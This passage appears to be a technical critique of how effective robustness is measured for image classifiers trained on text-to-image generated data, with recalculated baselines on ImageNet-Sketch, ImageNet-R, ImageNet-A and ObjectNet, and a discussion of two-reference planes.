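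| ImageNet-Sketch | 21.6 | 37.8 | −16.2 | 40.1 | 14.9 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.4 | 45.3 | −7.9 | 56.2 | 16.7 | 39.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 26.2 | 9.1 | 17.1 | 66.5 | 0.5 | 66.0 |
| ObjectNet | 19.4 | 49.9 | −30.5 | 39.4 | 2.3 | 37.1 |

An accuracy of −30.5% is impossible. An error of a few points wouldn't change this conclusion, because a ρ of 49.9 is possible only if the model labels at least 49.9% of ObjectNet correctly. The ImageNet-C value has the same problem.

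The likely cause is that the predictions come from a straight line fitted to raw percentages and extended far below the accuracies of the classifiers used to fit it. The ResNeXt-50 reaches 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on generated images and 78.4% with mixed training. Between those two points, the implied ObjectNet prediction rises by 67.6 points, a slope of about 1.5. This line reaches zero at an ImageNet accuracy of about 53%.

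Ordinary networks have a similar slope near the top of the range. Taesiri and colleagues report 69.5% on ImageNet and 27.6% on ObjectNet for ResNet-18, and 75.8% and 36.2% for ResNet-50. A straight line through those two points predicts −23% on ObjectNet for a classifier with 32.4% on ImageNet. This remains an inference, because Bansal and Grover call their baseline a linear function of standard classifiers but don't list the classifiers or mention a logit scale.

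One possible baseline is a straight line through AlexNet and ResNet-50 in the same published scores, with accuracies on a logit scale. It predicts the ObjectNet accuracy of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 to within about 1 point. It also predicts 41.0% for Bansal and Grover's ResNeXt-50 trained on photographs, which scores 40.6%. For their ResNeXt-50 trained on generated images it predicts 4.1%, so the effective robustness is about 15 points instead of 50. This last prediction is an extrapolation, because the model's ImageNet accuracy is below the 56.2% of AlexNet, the weakest network on the line.

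For the other test sets, a cruder estimate uses only the ResNeXt-50 trained on photographs. It assumes that each shift divides the odds of a correct answer by a fixed number, which is equivalent to setting w = 1 in the baseline formula. ObjectNet, for example, divides this network's odds by 5.3. The last column shows relative robustness, the change in accuracy from replacing the photographs with generated images.

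| Test set | Predicted | Recalculated ρ | Published ρ | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.2 | 17.4 | 37.8 | −3.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 8.8 | 28.6 | 45.3 | −4.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 9.1 | −42.3 |
| ObjectNet | 8.3 | 11.1 | 49.9 | −21.2 |

ObjectNet drops from first place to third, behind the two sets of drawings and renditions. The assumption about the odds changes the ObjectNet value, which is 11 points here and 15 with the line through AlexNet and ResNet-50. All four effective robustness values stay positive, but accuracy falls on every test set, so synthetic-only training fails the other requirement that Taori and colleagues set for a useful intervention.

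An effective robustness above 10 points on photographs would be unusually large compared with earlier results. Among accurate models, the largest gains that Taori and colleagues single out on their dataset shifts, which include ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, are about 1 to 2 points. ResNeXt models trained on 1 billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. The study's plots for ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet start at about 55% to 60% ImageNet accuracy, so they provide no direct evidence about how a classifier with 32% accuracy should behave.

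### Mixed training needs no baseline

Classifiers trained on both real and generated images can be compared without extrapolation. ResNeXt-50 has the same ImageNet accuracy with and without generated images in its training data, so subtracting its scores on each test gives a matched-accuracy comparison. Adding generated images raises accuracy by 15.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 14.0 on ImageNet-R, but lowers it by 2.0 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 on ObjectNet.

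The published values for the two drawing-like sets, 14.9 and 16.7, are close to this. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the published values are slightly positive (0.5 and 2.3), while the subtraction gives slightly negative ones. Averaging over other networks could explain the difference. The baseline could too, since positive effective robustness means only that a classifier beats the standard ones used in the fit. Given the implied prediction of 37.1%, the ResNeXt-50 trained on photographs alone would have an effective robustness of about 3.5 points on ObjectNet, more than the mixed classifiers' 2.3, so a small positive value is poor evidence that the generated images helped.

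### A baseline made from smaller sets of photographs

A better baseline for synthetic-only training would be weak classifiers trained on photographs. Fan and colleagues trained such classifiers, using ViT-B on five sets of real ImageNet images that range in size from 125,000 to the full 1.3 million.

| Photographs | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 36.3 | 5.7 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
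| 250,000 | 45.1 | 10.2 | 19.6 | 3.6 |
| 500,000 | 55.7 | 17.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 66.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 | 15.6 |
| 1.3 million | 68.8 | 31.2 | 42.2 | 18.7 |

ImageNet-V2 can stand in for ordinary accuracy. It is a fairer reference than the validation set, on which classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs have an extra advantage of several points. Least-squares lines through the five rows, on the logit scale, are:

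logit(Sketch) = 1.49 · logit(V2) − 1.92

logit(R) = 1.09 · logit(V2) − 1.18

logit(A) = 1.63 · logit(V2) − 2.88

An accuracy of 50% on ImageNet-V2 has a logit of zero, so at that accuracy the last two lines predict 23.5% on ImageNet-R and 5.3% on ImageNet-A. The lines for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are within about 1 point of the five real scores. The line for ImageNet-A is off by up to 1.8 points because the trend bends upwards, as it does among the models of Taori and colleagues.

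The next table compares classifiers trained only on generated images with these lines. Their ImageNet-V2 accuracies all fall within the range covered by the models trained on photographs. "Above line" is the actual score minus the predicted score, in points.

| Training images | Millions | V2 | Sketch, above line | R, above line | A, actual | A, predicted | A, above line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
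| Stable Diffusion, captions | 1 | 45.3 | 10 | 16 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, captions | 8 | 54.2 | 15 | 24 | 14.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, captions | 64 | 55.0 | 16 | 26 | 16.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Stable Diffusion, class names | 8 | 44.9 | 21 | 31 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 8 | 48.7 | 32 | 45 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Imagen, captions | 1 | 51.1 | 6 | 15 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
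| Imagen, captions | 8 | 58.7 | 8 | 20 | 16.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Muse, captions | 1 | 44.1 | 19 | 24 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Muse, captions | 8 | 51.0 | 22 | 29 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 10.1 |

The Stable Diffusion rows use a guidance scale of 2.

The gains on drawings and renditions remain after matching classifiers on ImageNet-V2 accuracy, and they are largest with the 80 templates. On ImageNet-A, no classifier trained on generated images reaches the 18.7% raw accuracy of the one trained on the full set of photographs, but every classifier in the table does better than expected of a photograph-trained classifier with the same ImageNet-V2 accuracy.

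Comparing models with similar ImageNet-V2 accuracy confirms this without a fitted line. Training on 500,000 photographs gives 55.7% on ImageNet-V2 and 5.8% on ImageNet-A. Training on 64 million caption-prompted Stable Diffusion images gives 55.0% and 16.0%, and training on 2 million Imagen images gives 55.0% and 11.9%. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs, so chance can't explain the gaps of 6 and 10 points on it.

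The shape of the baseline matters for classifiers outside the range. A classifier trained on the smallest set made with Stable Diffusion's default settings, 125,000 images generated from plain class names, scores 20.6% on ImageNet-V2, 15.4% on ImageNet-R and 1.7% on ImageNet-A. Measured against the logit lines, its effective robustness is about 9 points on ImageNet-R and 1 on ImageNet-A. Straight lines in raw percentages, fitted to the same five real rows, predict negative accuracies of −0.8% and −7.5%, which raises its effective robustness to about 16 and 9 points.

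### How far to trust the reversal on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-V2 covers all 1,000 classes, including the similar ones that text-to-image models often mix up. Those mix-ups lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but may do much less harm on ImageNet-A, whose 200 classes are easier to tell apart. ImageNet-V2 accuracy would then understate how well the classifier distinguishes those 200 classes, and the predicted ImageNet-A accuracy would be too low. The same applies to ImageNet-R, which also has 200 classes.

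Taori and colleagues and Shi and colleagues avoid this distortion by measuring ordinary accuracy on the classes that the test sets share. Fan and colleagues give only the full ImageNet-V2 score. The fitted line predicts 16.0% on ImageNet-A for a classifier that scores about 68% on ImageNet-V2, but the one trained on 64 million Stable Diffusion images scores 55%. The full score would have to understate its accuracy on the shared classes by 13 points, which is a lot to attribute to the class list. For the classifier trained on 1 million Imagen images, an understatement of about 5 points would be enough to explain the result, which is quite plausible.

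The matched classifiers also differ in training set size. A ViT-B trained on 250,000 photographs is limited by having few training images, while one trained on 8 million generated images is limited by flaws in the images. These limitations may affect ImageNet-A accuracy differently. When the training sets are the same size, the deficit returns, with 15.6% accuracy for 1 million photographs and 7.2% to 7.9% for 1 million caption-prompted images from any of the three generators. ImageNet-A's adversarial filtering probably also favours the classifiers trained on generated images.

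The reversal therefore doesn't show that classifiers learn anything special about ImageNet-A's photographs from generated images. But it does weaken the claim that generated images lack something ImageNet-A tests in particular. If they did, these classifiers should fall below the line, and they are all above it. The poor recognition of photographs that also appears on ImageNet-V2 is enough to explain their low raw scores.

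Fan and colleagues report no comparable table for ObjectNet, so the rough values of 11 to 15 points from Bansal and Grover's data are harder to check, though they point in the same direction.

### A matched comparison that goes the other way

Models trained on generated images aren't always more robust than models trained on real images with the same ImageNet accuracy. Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models and tested them on various other datasets without further training. The table compares three models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

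| Test set | 64M real | 371M generated | 64M mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55.1 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects in tiny pictures | 90.9 | 51.9 | 90.8 |
| STL-10, similar objects in larger pictures | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 39.8 | 20.6 | 37.5 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 46.8 | 28.8 | 45.5 |
| Pets, breeds of cat and dog | 75.0 | 79.6 | 76.3 |

The model trained on generated images trails by 39 points on CIFAR-10 and ties on STL-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, while STL-10 images are 96 by 96. The loss of detail seems the likely cause, which would fit the poor results on pixelated and compressed photographs in the corruption tests, but the two datasets' images also come from different sources.

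The supervised ViT-B encoders show no such gap on CIFAR-10 after a new final layer has been fitted to that dataset. Among encoders that score about 45% on ImageNet-V2, the one trained on 250,000 photographs reaches 85.2% on CIFAR-10, and the one trained on 1 million images generated from captions reaches 84.3%. Generated images may therefore teach usable features for tiny pictures, and the difficulty may be in applying a classifier to those pictures without adjusting it. The CLIP and supervised results can't settle this because they come from different kinds of model.

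### Two reference test sets

All of the fits above use ImageNet-like photographs as the reference, which puts classifiers trained on generated images at a disadvantage on the reference score. A lower reference score lowers the predicted accuracy under shift, which makes effective robustness look higher. Shi and colleagues showed how serious this bias can be by comparing classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs.

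When accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the models trained on YFCC mostly lie above those trained on ImageNet, so they appear more robust. The order mostly reverses when held-out YFCC images replace ImageNet as the reference, although the networks and their ImageNet-V2 scores are unchanged. In each plot, the models that appear more robust are the ones whose training data does not match the reference.

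Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both references together:

β(x, y) = expit(wₓ · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on the ImageNet test set and y is accuracy on a test set drawn from the other training source. The weights wₓ and w_y set how much each accuracy contributes. On the logit scale, the formula describes a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's height above or below that plane.

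Shi and colleagues needed models with many combinations of x and y to fit the plane, so they trained networks on 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They used 103 models for the YFCC comparison and 107 for a similar one with LAION. Because YFCC and LAION have no class labels, the researchers labelled a picture only when its tags or caption matched exactly one ImageNet class. They kept 50 pictures per class for testing, so the LAION test set had 20,400 pictures from 408 classes.

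The effect is greatest for LAION. The table shows the average effective robustness, in points, of 14 CLIP models that Shi and colleagues trained on LAION and of released CLIP models trained on the much larger LAION-400M.

| Test set | Trained by Shi and colleagues, ImageNet reference | Both references | Released models, ImageNet reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
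| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |

With ImageNet as the only reference, CLIP appears to have a large advantage on drawings and renditions and a small one on photographs, much like the classifiers trained on both real and generated images. Adding LAION as a second reference removes nearly all of this advantage, because CLIP's accuracy on drawings is about what its accuracy on held-out LAION images predicts. Little of the advantage can therefore be credited to CLIP's training method.

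The plane also fits better on ImageNet-R, where it explains 98% of the variation among the LAION, ImageNet and mixed models, compared with 22% for a single line (R² = 0.216). However, an extra variable always improves a fit to the same data, and least squares pulls the average error towards zero. The released models are better evidence because Shi and colleagues left them out of the fit. The average effective robustness of these models over the four test sets falls from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remain on ImageNet-R.

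### Held-out generated images as the second reference

For classifiers trained on generated images, the natural second reference is a held-out set of generated images. This set is easier to make than one from LAION because every generated image comes with a class name.

Bansal and Grover's 50,000 held-out generated images are such a set. Mixed training improves their ResNeXt-101 far more on these images than on real validation images, so a plane would predict higher accuracy for the mixed classifier on any shifted test set where w_y is positive.

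The size of w_y needed to absorb the whole gain is easy to estimate. On the generated test set, ResNeXt-101 goes from 55.9% to 89.0%, which raises the logit by 1.85. On ImageNet-Sketch, mixed training takes ResNeXt-50 from 25.0% to 40.1%, a rise of 0.70. If the two networks respond alike and ordinary accuracy stays fixed, the weight that leaves no effective robustness is:

w_y = 0.70 / 1.85 ≈ 0.38

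On ImageNet-R, where accuracy rises from 42.2% to 56.2%, the same calculation gives 0.30, also a modest weight. With a weight of 0.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, the predicted score would be 32.6%, and half of the 15-point gain would remain. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, where mixed training slightly lowers ResNeXt-50's accuracy, any positive weight would make its effective robustness more negative.

Two classifiers can't determine the weight w_y, because some value of it will always account for the difference between them. A proper test needs many classifiers, trained on different numbers of photographs, different numbers of generated images, and different mixtures of the two. Bansal and Grover already trained networks on several mixtures for another experiment, and scoring those networks on the generated test set would supply part of the data. Training on smaller sets would add classifiers with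 low accuracy.

The meaning of the result would depend on the prompts used to generate the second reference set. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are close to each other compared with the shifted test set. A set generated from the 80 templates fits that assumption poorly, because many of its pictures are sketches, toys and origami. Controlling for accuracy on those pictures would remove from the result much of the ability that ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R measure.

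A reference set made only from photographic prompts would be a stricter test of general robustness. If models still scored well above the plane on ImageNet-Sketch, recognising generated photographs would not be enough to explain the gain. If the gain disappeared only with the template reference, exposure to generated renditions would be the better explanation. Either way, developers would still benefit from higher accuracy on drawings.
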